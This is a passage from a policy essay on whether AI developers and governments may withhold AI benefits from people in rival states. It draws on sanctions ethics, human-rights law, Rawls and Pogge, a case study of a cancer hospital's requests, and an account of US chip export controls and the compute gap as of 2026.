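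An argument from beneficence starts from the principle, accepted by people of many moral outlooks, that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Critics can object that building frontier AI takes huge sums of money and years of effort. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that this sacrifice is small relative to what the whole world could gain, though they acknowledge that some philosophers, such as Richard Miller, think its absolute size matters however large the gain. They discuss money and effort, but a democracy facing a hostile state may worry more about being attacked. Sharing a benefit that seriously raised that risk would be a large sacrifice in both relative and absolute terms. Beneficence therefore strongly supports exporting a vaccine, but supports exporting a data centre only if the danger is small.

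Luck also matters. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country, and did nothing to cause this. If such differences are unfair, lucky people have some responsibility to reduce them, and technology is a powerful way to do it. Followers of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick would say that people have no duty to fix an unfair situation they did not cause. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that fairness matters in everyday morality, and that it need not be the only basis of justice. This is their weakest answer because it depends on the other arguments. Still, the point about luck applies especially well to people living under dictatorships, since nobody chooses to be born under one. A country that withheld medicine from them because of their nationality would add to their bad luck.

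In their "global tree of knowledge" argument, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh claim that AI developers should give something back because they draw on a common stock: the logic of Leibniz and Boole, publicly funded science and data that vast numbers of people produced. Nozick argued that people who passively receive a benefit do not normally owe anything for it, but AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. A sceptic might also doubt that fishers or small children contributed anything, but nobody can trace contributions person by person, so the practical course is to share with everyone. Chinese researchers have contributed a good deal to the science behind AI, so on this argument China's people have a strong claim to its benefits. The argument also allows those who hold knowledge with dangerous uses to keep it back and share the benefits through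 tools or services.

The last argument concerns the world economy, where trade rules, capital markets and sanctions have large effects on people who never agreed to them, and states back these rules with force. Many philosophers think that institutions with so much power must distribute their advantages fairly. Others think that duty arises only within a state, where people share a constitution and a legal system. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that an economy in which hunger affects 650 million people is unjust even by undemanding accounts of global justice. Export controls are also rules that states impose on people who never agreed to them. A hospital that is outbid for chips has had bad luck in a market, but if a foreign government forbids the sale, the hospital can reasonably demand a justification.

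### The right to science

International law has recognised a version of the claim since the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), in which Article 27 gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the clause because they saw access to science as a condition of economic development. Article 2 rules out any distinction based on the political status of a person's country, so the right does not depend on living in a democracy.

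Unlike the Declaration, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) is a treaty. Its Article 15 recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", and Article 12 adds a right to the highest attainable standard of health. States promise to work towards these rights both individually and through international assistance. China ratified the Covenant in 2001, according to Human Rights in China. The United States has signed it but not ratified it, according to the Center for HIV Law and Policy. The Covenant therefore binds China, the main target of AI denial, but not the United States, which leads that effort. It also binds the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose cooperation the chip controls need.

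The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) sets out what the right involves. Such comments carry authority but do not bind states as the treaty does. The committee wants states to share the benefits of science internationally, especially with developing countries, and to give everyone the best available applications of science needed for health. It also reads the right as including participation in science. This goes further than the material benefit Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend, and shipments of finished drugs alone would not provide it. The committee presumes that steps backwards are impermissible, including legal changes that reduce international scientific collaboration.

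States may still limit the right. Under Article 4 of the Covenant, a limit must have a basis in law, be compatible with the nature of the right, and serve only "the general welfare in a democratic society". The committee also requires limits to be proportionate, so if several measures would achieve a legitimate aim, the state must choose the least restrictive. A ban on exporting chips to weapons laboratories could pass, but one that also stopped finished medicines would fail, because the narrower ban would protect people just as well. A government also cannot use the Covenant to demand surveillance technology, because under Article 5 nothing in the Covenant gives a state a right to destroy the rights of others.

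### Harming civilians to press their rulers

Economic sanctions raised the same questions long before AI did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* distinguishes sanctions that apply pressure from sanctions that deny resources directly. Pressure makes a country worse off until its government changes course. Direct denial, such as an arms embargo, takes away what the government needs to carry out the policy the sanctions target.

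In *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine* (1999), the philosopher Joy Gordon compares sanctions on a whole economy to a siege. The besieging army cuts off food and fuel, and the defenders give what remains to their soldiers and leaders. Children, the old and the sick die first, although they pose the least threat and have the least influence over policy. The just war tradition, which considers when and how it is right to fight, forbids deliberate attacks on such people.

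Defenders of sanctions often reply that they don't intend the suffering, appealing to the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm that is foreseen but not intended. Gordon answers that the civilians' suffering is a means to the end, because sanctions that work through economic hardship cannot succeed unless the hardship happens. Gordon contrasts this with a bomb meant for a military base that destroys a school half a mile away, where the raid would have succeeded just as well had the school survived. Gordon exempts "smart" sanctions that affect only leaders, for example by freezing their foreign bank accounts.

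Her example suggests testing an AI policy by asking whether it would work just as well if no patient suffered. Chip controls meant to slow weapons design pass this test, because the delay to cancer research is a side effect. Withholding a cancer drug fails, because it does nothing to weaken an army and could influence the government only through the distress of patients and their families. Chip controls would also fail if their purpose became to keep the rival country poor. A policy of denial could easily drift in that direction, since Amodei and others expect AI to be a main source of economic power. The test also affects the coalition strategy, which offers AI's benefits as a reward for joining. If people already have a claim to a medicine, it would be wrong for the coalition to withhold it to get their government to join.

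Several writers defend sanctions on grounds of necessity and proportion. Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, see sanctions as an alternative to war, so they think civilians may have to put up with temporary, lesser harms, but they insist that food, medicine and shelter remain available. Lori Damrosch goes further, accepting harm to innocent people where the aim is as important as stopping genocide, provided the sanctioning states keep the harm as small as they can. Noam Zohar argues that a country that sells weapons to a government it suspects of planning atrocities is complicit, so it has a duty to stop selling. *More Ethical than Not* (1999), a reply to Gordon, blames the failures of sanctions on poor design and implementation and denies that sanctions are wrong in themselves.

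Zohar's argument appeals to supporters of AI denial because it requires the seller to justify the sale. But many people would call a seller an accomplice only if it knew about the crime or intended it, and suspicion is a much lower standard. Zohar's principle also covers too much. An army can't fight without food, yet few people think that this justifies stopping food exports to a country whose army commits crimes.

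Another problem with AI denial is that it is mostly preventive. Just war theorists usually accept sanctions against an actual or imminent attack, or against extremely serious abuses, but not against a distant danger. Gordon made this objection about Iraq. Critics in the late 1990s accused it of having the means to make chemical and biological weapons, and she pointed out that any country with a pharmaceutical industry has those means. The danger from powerful AI is even more speculative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, questions why an arms embargo should have to meet the conditions for starting a war, since refusing to sell somebody a weapon is not an attack. This is a good answer for missiles, but it is weaker for a technology with mostly civilian uses. A government should target its restrictions more precisely when the danger is more remote.

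### The sanctions on Iraq

The United Nations imposed almost complete sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after it invaded Kuwait, and kept most of them until 2003. Their harm to civilians became the central case in this debate, but the number of deaths is seriously disputed. Gordon cites an estimate that the sanctions killed 237,000 children under five. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives UNICEF's figure of 500,000. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* reports two rival estimates of extra deaths among young children. One is 380,000 to 480,000 between 1991 and 1998, from the Gulf War and the sanctions together. The other is no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996.

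Later research casts doubt on the high figures. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in BMJ Global Health that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey behind UNICEF's estimate, and that later surveys showed no major rise in child mortality after 1990. This weakens Gordon's claim that the sanctions killed more people than the war, but not her objection to using civilian hardship as a means. There was certainly hardship. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi health ministry finding that health funding fell by 90 per cent in the 1990s. Sanctions were only one cause of Iraq's decline, since income per person had already fallen by 57 per cent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran.

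The sanctions on Iraq exempted medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. But they stopped the oil exports that had paid for both, and large-scale relief through the oil-for-food programme began only in 1996. Clean water requires pumps, electricity and chlorine, and chlorine is also a chemical weapon. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Sanctions*, Gordon says the United States pressed the Security Council hard to keep Iraq from rebuilding. An exemption for medical AI could fail in similar ways. A hospital may be allowed to use a diagnostic service but lack the money, the internet connection or the scanner. Officials who license dual-use goods also have a reason to refuse, because they will be blamed if a sale helps build a weapon but probably not if a patient goes untreated.

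The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote in *General Comment No. 8* (1997), while the Iraq sanctions were in force, that people do not forfeit their basic economic and social rights because their leaders have broken international rules on peace and security. Both the targeted state and the international community must do everything possible to protect the core of those rights. This position allows sanctions, but the people living under them keep their claim to medicine.

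### Outlaw states and burdened societies

The American philosopher John Rawls gave democracies more freedom to treat countries differently. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he thought liberal societies should treat "decent" non-liberal peoples as equals in their foreign policy. A decent people, in his sense, may have no competitive elections, but it does not attack its neighbours, it respects basic human rights and it consults its members through the groups they belong to.

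Two of his other categories bear directly on denial. An outlaw state refuses to follow reasonable international rules. It may go to war to advance its own interests or violate its people's human rights. Liberal and decent peoples may condemn such a state, refuse it economic assistance, exclude it from cooperative arrangements and, in grave cases, intervene by force. A burdened society is not aggressive, but it lacks the political traditions, skills or resources to run itself justly. Better-off peoples have a duty to help it. That duty ends when the society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still poor compared with others.

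On Rawls's account, aggression and the abuse of basic rights can justify denying a state the advantages of AI, but authoritarian rule alone cannot. He would therefore accept some autocracies and reject the view, which Amodei has raised, that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government. China's treatment of the Uyghurs counts heavily against calling it decent in Rawls's sense.

Rawls's categories describe whole societies, so they work poorly when a government and its people need different treatment. North Korea is both poor and dangerous. Its patients need the help that Rawls reserves for burdened societies, while its government deserves the treatment he recommends for outlaw states. Rawls says that the civilians of an outlaw state are usually not to blame for its wars, because their leaders keep them ignorant and feed them propaganda. But he gives them no clear claim to foreign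 medicine. His list of human rights includes the means of subsistence and corresponds roughly to Articles 3 to 18 of the Declaration, so it leaves out the right to science.

Thomas Pogge objects that Rawls asks too little of rich countries. Rawls thought that a society's wealth depends mainly on its own political culture, but Pogge points to international rules that reward bad government. Whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil and borrow money in its name, and foreigners will treat the sales and debts as valid. This makes coups more profitable and helps dictators stay in power. If other countries help sustain a dictatorship, their duties to its subjects go beyond charity and do not end at Rawls's cutoff.

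Rawls's defenders can answer that countries under the same international rules have fared very differently, so domestic institutions must matter a great deal. Both points can be true. Pogge's applies directly to AI, because companies from democracies have sold surveillance systems to autocracies. A democracy that allowed such sales could hardly claim that it had no responsibility for what happened to the people under surveillance.

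### How far a government may favour its own citizens

Most people think a government may do more for its own citizens, who pay its taxes and live under its laws, than for foreigners. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can accept this, because they claim that everyone should receive something significant, which leaves room for some to receive more. Even Thomas Nagel, a philosopher sceptical of global principles of distributive justice, thinks we owe some minimal concern to foreigners who face starvation or an early death from an easily preventable disease.

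How far a government may favour its own citizens depends heavily on scarcity. If a factory has produced 100,000 courses of a new drug and 150,000 citizens need it, the government can defend treating them first. Once the factory can make more for a few dollars each, citizens lose nothing when foreigners receive them, and citizenship is no longer a reason to refuse. Any number of factories can use a drug's design at once, but a chip that serves a foreign hospital cannot serve a local one at the same time. A government may therefore favour its own citizens more in allocating chips than in sharing the discoveries that come from them.

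A government may also refuse to expose its citizens to serious danger for the sake of a smaller benefit abroad. But it judges its own case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that law enforcement normally requires an impartial authority, which a state in dispute with another state is not. Foreign patients have no vote, and domestic companies can lobby for restrictions that would hurt a competitor and benefit them. A government that refuses access should therefore be able to name the misuse it fears and explain how refusing would prevent it.

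### A hospital makes three requests

Suppose a 600-bed cancer hospital in a provincial city writes to an American AI company. The hospital is in an authoritarian country that has a large army and is a rival of the United States. The hospital asks first for a leukaemia drug that the company's AI discovered, then for a service that reads scans, and finally for a general frontier model.

The company should supply the drug because the patients' claim rests on a basic right and their need is urgent. Refusing would not weaken any army, and it could achieve something only by making the patients suffer. Treating them may free money for the government to spend on missiles, but so does supplying food, and if the hospital pays a normal price, the sale takes money out of the country. Requiring payment should not exclude the poor, and licensing a local manufacturer might serve them better than imports.

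The case for refusing to sell a drug begins when the drug itself could be used as a weapon. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like anaesthetics into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 100 hostages died. Orders far beyond the number of patients, or deliveries to a weapons laboratory, would justify limiting the quantity of such an anaesthetic and perhaps stopping sales completely. Evidence of military use would almost never justify restricting the leukaemia drug. Deliveries to army hospitals would not count against the sale, because soldiers with leukaemia are patients too. If the ruling party kept the drug for its own members, the right response would be to find another distributor.

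The scan-reading service, a form of hosted access, needs more care. An army could use it to treat its wounded, which would be humane and give only a small military advantage. Police could misuse patients' data, for example by using scans or genetic tests to identify people. The research on Chinese local governments is somewhat reassuring, since only the AI that police had bought seemed to dampen unrest. The company can also design the service to return only medical findings.

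Here the company should start by saying yes, with conditions. It could limit the service to the kinds of scan the hospital performs and check that the volume is plausible. If a hospital that normally takes 300 scans a day began sending 20,000, the company would have reason to ask questions. If images of healthy young men arrived in batches from a military address, it might suspect that the army was screening recruits, and it could close that account while continuing to serve patients. Refusing the whole hospital would be justified only if the misuse was serious and the company could not separate it from treatment.

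The case for refusing the hospital a general frontier model is strong even before anyone has misused it. The hospital could use the model to summarise research, plan treatments and train nurses, but someone else with the same access could look for flaws in a power grid's software or plan the surveillance of a city. Even an honest hospital may have to obey an order to share its password. Narrower services could also meet many of the hospital's medical needs, whereas the leukaemia drug has no substitute.

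Much then depends on whether the hospital wants hosted access or the weights. With hosted access, the company might begin with a restricted medical version and widen access over time if the requests concerned the hospital's own cases. Requests for help with pathogens or network intrusion, or logins from a defence institute, would justify suspending access. If the company handed over the weights, it could not take them back. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts precaution against serious and effectively irreversible harm, even without scientific certainty. If the model could substantially help with weapons or mass repression, the company has sufficient reason to withhold the weights from an institution under the rival's control, even without proof that the army plans to use them.

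After the refusal, the company and its government still have a duty to provide the medical benefits in another form. The company also needs to review the refusal as the technology spreads. A hospital in China can already download an open-weight model about three months behind the public frontier. Refusing it an equally capable American model would deny the army nothing, and could still deprive the hospital of a service that is easier to use. If American models moved two years ahead, a refusal would protect more people from attack but also deprive more patients of treatment, and the company would have to weigh those effects again.

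## How access is restricted and what the restrictions have achieved

Refusing a frontier model to a cancer hospital in a rival state protects people only if that state's army cannot get the same abilities another way. The United States and its partners try to block other routes at several points, from the machines that print chips to the accounts through which customers use finished models. Most of the American rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. It issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and strengthened them a year later, to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

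### Chipmaking equipment

China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its factories rely on an older technology, deep ultraviolet lithography. The older machines can still print fairly advanced chips, but more slowly and with more defects. The Netherlands and Japan license their own companies' exports. Under a foreign direct product rule, US export law also covers machines built abroad if American technology went into making them. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended this coverage to more foreign-made items. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the department also added eight entries to the US control list and revised eight others, covering chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory and related software.

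High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. Without enough of it, the processor sits idle much of the time. Anthropic reports that China cannot yet make this memory at scale, so export controls on it can hold back Chinese AI chips even when a Chinese factory can make the processor.

The equipment controls affect every advanced chip factory in China, whoever its customers are. They are incomplete because the factories keep the machines they bought earlier, and suppliers are still allowed to sell and service some deep ultraviolet tools. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that several critical advanced tools remain legal to export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

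### Chips

Nvidia needs a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Officials have changed their minds several times about when to grant one. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the limits then in force. The Trump administration blocked it, then let sales resume in 2025 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). By December 2026, Washington was allowing sales of the more powerful H200 case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

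A ban on sales would achieve little if a Chinese company could design its own chip and pay a factory in Taiwan to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore set out checks for chip factories and companies that package and test chips. If the government has not approved the designer, the factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. In November 2026 the Commerce Department reduced the number of ways to show otherwise.

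Chips still reach China despite the restrictions. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. That figure is unproven and covers only one case. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, the sum would buy about 67,000 chips, enough for a training cluster of the size that Sastry and colleagues describe. A separate federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer, helped to divert technology to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

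Another gap is that restrictions on a company may not cover its affiliates. The United States keeps a blacklist of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American technology. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of some listed companies, then suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. Members of Congress have criticised the administration for declining to add dozens of Chinese companies to a blacklist, as Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports.

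### Renting chips in other countries

For most of 2026 a Chinese company could rent computing power that it was not allowed to buy, because export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic, citing the Financial Times, wrote in May that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In June Josh Gottheimer and another member of Congress proposed a Cloud Security Act, under which cloud companies could voluntarily report suspicious customers. Gottheimer complained in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy".

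The law changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It regulates the supply of chips to data centres rather than the rental of computing power. Anyone who exports advanced chips to a data centre, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. One that was already serving them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

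The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A Chinese company can therefore still rent the few dozen chips needed to run one copy of a large model, but not the tens of thousands needed to train a frontier model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the rule counts data centres that share resources as a single system.

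The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. This arrangement keeps smugglers out, but it also gives American companies an advantage, since an American cloud company can get chips for a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one. The rule formally cancels an earlier, unenforced one that sorted countries into tiers.

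The rule's success depends on operators finding out who owns their customers and on foreign governments caring who those owners are. The Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tougher licensing. It will have to enforce a rule it did not write, which its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen such an arrangement. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule.

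### The bills before Congress

A later administration could withdraw any of these rules, as the current one withdrew the tiers. Congress is close to writing some of them into law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three acts on chips:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips. It would also block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
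- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location of their advanced chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China. McGuire says the version in the bill is softer than the original but would still stop exports of several advanced tools that use American technology.

McGuire adds that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. On 9 December The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

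In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led the lobbying that removed a similar measure from that year's defence bill. The company's influence fell sharply in November 2026, after reports of Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. The scandal explains the timing of the vote better than any new evidence about whether controls work. Opponents still object to the measures themselves. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, warns that they would harm the American chip industry, and Beijing has called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

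### Closed models and distillation

Further down the supply chain, companies enforce most of the restrictions. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. These policies affect ordinary customers as well as state laboratories. Their effect is limited because people can open accounts under false identities, and Chinese users who lose access can switch to Chinese models.

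Model weights now have no export classification of their own. The tiered rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the November 2026 rule removed that category. For now, keeping weights from a rival depends heavily on the owner's security.

Distillation gets round these barriers because it copies a model using only the model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers, and OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. The companies can look for groups of accounts that behave like one customer, close them and warn each other. The White House science office has published a memo on the practice, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that such copying is illegal.

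It is harder to establish how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. Anthropic relies mainly on testimony, quoting a former ByteDance researcher, who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it a "back door". Both are credible because the Chinese side has less reason to admit to distillation. But the American companies have a strong commercial reason to describe a rival's progress as theft, and neither statement separates what a laboratory copied from what it developed itself. Distillation also takes compute, so a shortage of chips limits how much a laboratory can copy.

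### How large is the gap in compute?

The two estimates that Anthropic cites measure different things. The first, in which Huawei's output falls from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027, is a forecast of new production based on the two companies' product plans. It multiplies the performance of the chips each company intends to make by the number it expects to produce. It leaves out China's existing chips, imports, rented capacity and other chipmakers. It also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would add to the American total.

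Huawei's share can fall while its output grows. If Huawei increased production by half in 2027 while Nvidia tripled its own, Huawei's share would drop from 4 to 2 per cent, but China would still have more compute than before. The comparison also covers only arithmetic performance and leaves out memory, which matters just as much when a chip is running a finished model. That is why the H20 was valuable to Chinese buyers although it was far from the fastest chip available.

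The second estimate, of an elevenfold American advantage, compares whole countries. It assumes tighter restrictions, so it shows what stronger controls might achieve, not what the present ones have achieved. Still, both estimates put the American advantage in compute at roughly tenfold or more, and Chinese executives have named the shortage of chips as a main constraint. Anthropic quotes one who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge".

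### Why the models are closer than the chips

The gap between American and Chinese models looks much smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic put it at "at least several months", which is consistent with Raschka's later figure of three months and the nine months that Ahmed reports as possible. These estimates measure how long ago the best American model was about as good as the best Chinese model is today, and they vary with the tests used. Developers in both countries may also be keeping better models to themselves. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to do this, so comparisons based on open-weight models could make China look further behind than it is.

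A tenfold advantage in compute can shrink to a lead of a few months because progress at the frontier has come from multiplying the compute used in training, and any one model gets only part of its country's total. Suppose that the United States has 11 units of compute and China has one. The leading American company puts 5 per cent of the American total into its largest training run, because it has several domestic competitors and hundreds of millions of users to serve. The leading Chinese company puts in 20 per cent of China's total. The American run then uses 0.55 units and the Chinese run 0.2, a ratio of 2.75 to 1.

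Now suppose that the effective compute behind frontier models, meaning raw compute multiplied by improvements in efficiency, grows tenfold each year in both countries. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level is

lag in years = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly growth).

For a ratio of 2.75 and tenfold growth, that gives 0.44 years, or a little over five months. If both companies used the same share of their country's compute, the ratio would be 11 and the lag would be about a year. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the lag depends on the share of a country's compute that one company uses. Distillation, published research and rented chips would shorten the lag further.

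The same arithmetic shows why Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. If controls stopped rentals and smuggling, or if American companies put a larger share of their compute into research, the ratio between the largest training runs would move towards the ratio between the countries' total compute. At tenfold annual growth, a two-year lead would still need a ratio of 100 to 1. A smaller ratio could produce that lead only if progress slowed or, as Anthropic expects, if AI systems that do AI research gave the leader an advantage that this formula leaves out.

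Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Two countries may have models of nearly equal ability while one can run ten times as many copies, and tests of a single model will not reveal the difference. A few copies may be enough to find a particular software flaw, but the number of chips is decisive for running the millions that Amodei imagines. Chip controls therefore limit the scale at which a rival can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best model.

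### Do controls help China's own chipmakers?

Nvidia argues that China will get AI chips one way or another, and that America is better off if those chips are American. Developers write software for the chips they have, so if they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will write it for Huawei's chips. Huawei's chips would then improve as the company gained customers, and might win buyers in other countries. Huang has argued that China's dependence on American designs serves American interests better than exclusion does. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the argument more crudely in 2025, when he spoke of selling enough to get Chinese developers "addicted". Nvidia would earn a great deal from such a policy, but the companies that favour controls have interests too, since chips that do not go to China are available to American AI companies, including Anthropic.

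Lutnick's remark also exposed a weakness in the argument, which is that a country can become dependent on a supplier only if its government permits the purchases. Phenomenal World reports that the remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and that China's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Beijing had good reason to refuse, because a supplier can threaten to stop selling once a country depends on it.

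Chinese demand for American hardware has continued since that decision. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad before the rules tightened. This suggests that Huawei's chips are still a poor substitute. It also offers Nvidia some support, since developers who prefer its chips have not finished moving to a rival's.

It is difficult to say whether the controls have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. They did not start it, since China adopted its Made in China 2025 strategy and set up its main chip investment fund years earlier. But they may have given Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have rejected, and those purchases help fund better ones. Anthropic's Chinese executive, however, dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.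 If he is right, controls do little to speed up that progress and sales would do little to delay it, which weakens both sides' arguments.

The evidence on efficiency is stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed roughly as well as a leading OpenAI model at far lower cost, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. Phenomenal World argues that supporters of controls face a dilemma, because either DeepSeek managed without restricted chips, which means China does not need them, or it obtained them illegally, which means the ban does not work.

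A restriction can slow a rival without stopping it, by making chips scarcer, more expensive and harder to obtain reliably. The dilemma leaves out this possibility, in which DeepSeek could have been both inventive and short of chips. Anthropic adds that discovering more efficient methods takes many experiments, and that a company with more compute gains more from each discovery. Once a laboratory publishes an efficient method, American companies can use it too, so the gap between the United States and China may not narrow.

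That reply is more convincing when the aim is to stay ahead than when it is to prevent a specific danger. If designing a particular weapon requires a certain level of AI ability, each gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips needed to reach that level, however far ahead the leader is. Controls can therefore preserve an American lead for years while delaying the weapon by only months.

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so the controls' effect can only be inferred. They have most likely limited how much AI China can run and, to a smaller extent, the quality of its best models. There is no good evidence that they have slowed the Chinese military in particular.

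### How well the tools separate soldiers from patients

Equipment controls hardly distinguish military from civilian use. They don't restrict production of the older types of chips found in cars and many medical devices, but an advanced factory that cannot get a machine loses all its potential output, whether the buyers would have been military or civilian. The effect on patients is slow and indirect, so it is easy to overlook.

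Export licensing lets officials ask who is buying chips, but they cannot know what the buyer will do with them in two years. If a hospital bought chips, the tracking that the Chip Security Act requires would help show whether they had left the hospital, but not what the hospital, or someone giving it orders, was using them to compute.

Renting ought to allow more precise restrictions, because an operator can limit or end a customer's access at any time. The November rule makes little use of this. It sorts customers by where they are headquartered and how much compute they use. Its summary exempts only one civilian use, commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. The Commerce Department says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The same could be said of much medical research, yet a Chinese drug company that wants to rent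 2,000 chips to study proteins can do so only if its supplier gets a licence. Protein research is a harder case than shopping because it could contribute to biological weapons, but that concern does not apply to software that reads cancer scans.

The most precise way to restrict a hosted model is to refuse individual requests, which is what companies do for customers everywhere else. For China, they mostly use the least precise restriction, a ban on the whole country and on businesses that Chinese companies own. There is some reason for this, because no filter catches everything and a customer's harmless questions may be part of an attempt at distillation. But companies already trust their filters to stop terrorists in other countries from designing pathogens, so they need to explain why the same filters would be useless for customers in China, such as an oncologist in Wuhan.

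Measures against distillation are based on patterns of use, largely regardless of the user's purpose. If they work, honest customers lose little beyond some privacy and convenience. People who have never had an account lose more, because some of the cheap open-weight models that clinics and small companies download may have gained part of their ability through distillation.

A shortage of compute also affects some parts of a country more than others. Some specialised military systems need few chips, and a government that controls the supply can give its army and police priority, so hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses would feel the shortage first. Controls on compute are therefore best justified against uses that need enormous quantities of it, such as training frontier models or running millions of copies at once, because a government cannot meet those needs just by giving its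 army priority.

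## How benefits can be shared without giving away the means of dominance

A shortage of compute hurts civilians before it hurts an army, so a government that restricts chips needs another way to share AI's benefits, both with people in the restricted country and with third countries it wants to accept limits on their own AI. Whatever it shares should be valuable but should not help the recipient, or a thief, build weapons or a rival frontier model.

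### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, offers a plan for doing this. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their hold over the chip supply chain to found an agreement among states. Every member would make three commitments:

- Safety regulation: members hold frontier AI in their territory to common standards, aimed only at global catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. Developers test each model for dangerous abilities before release, and a model without them falls outside the agreement. Governments find the developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.
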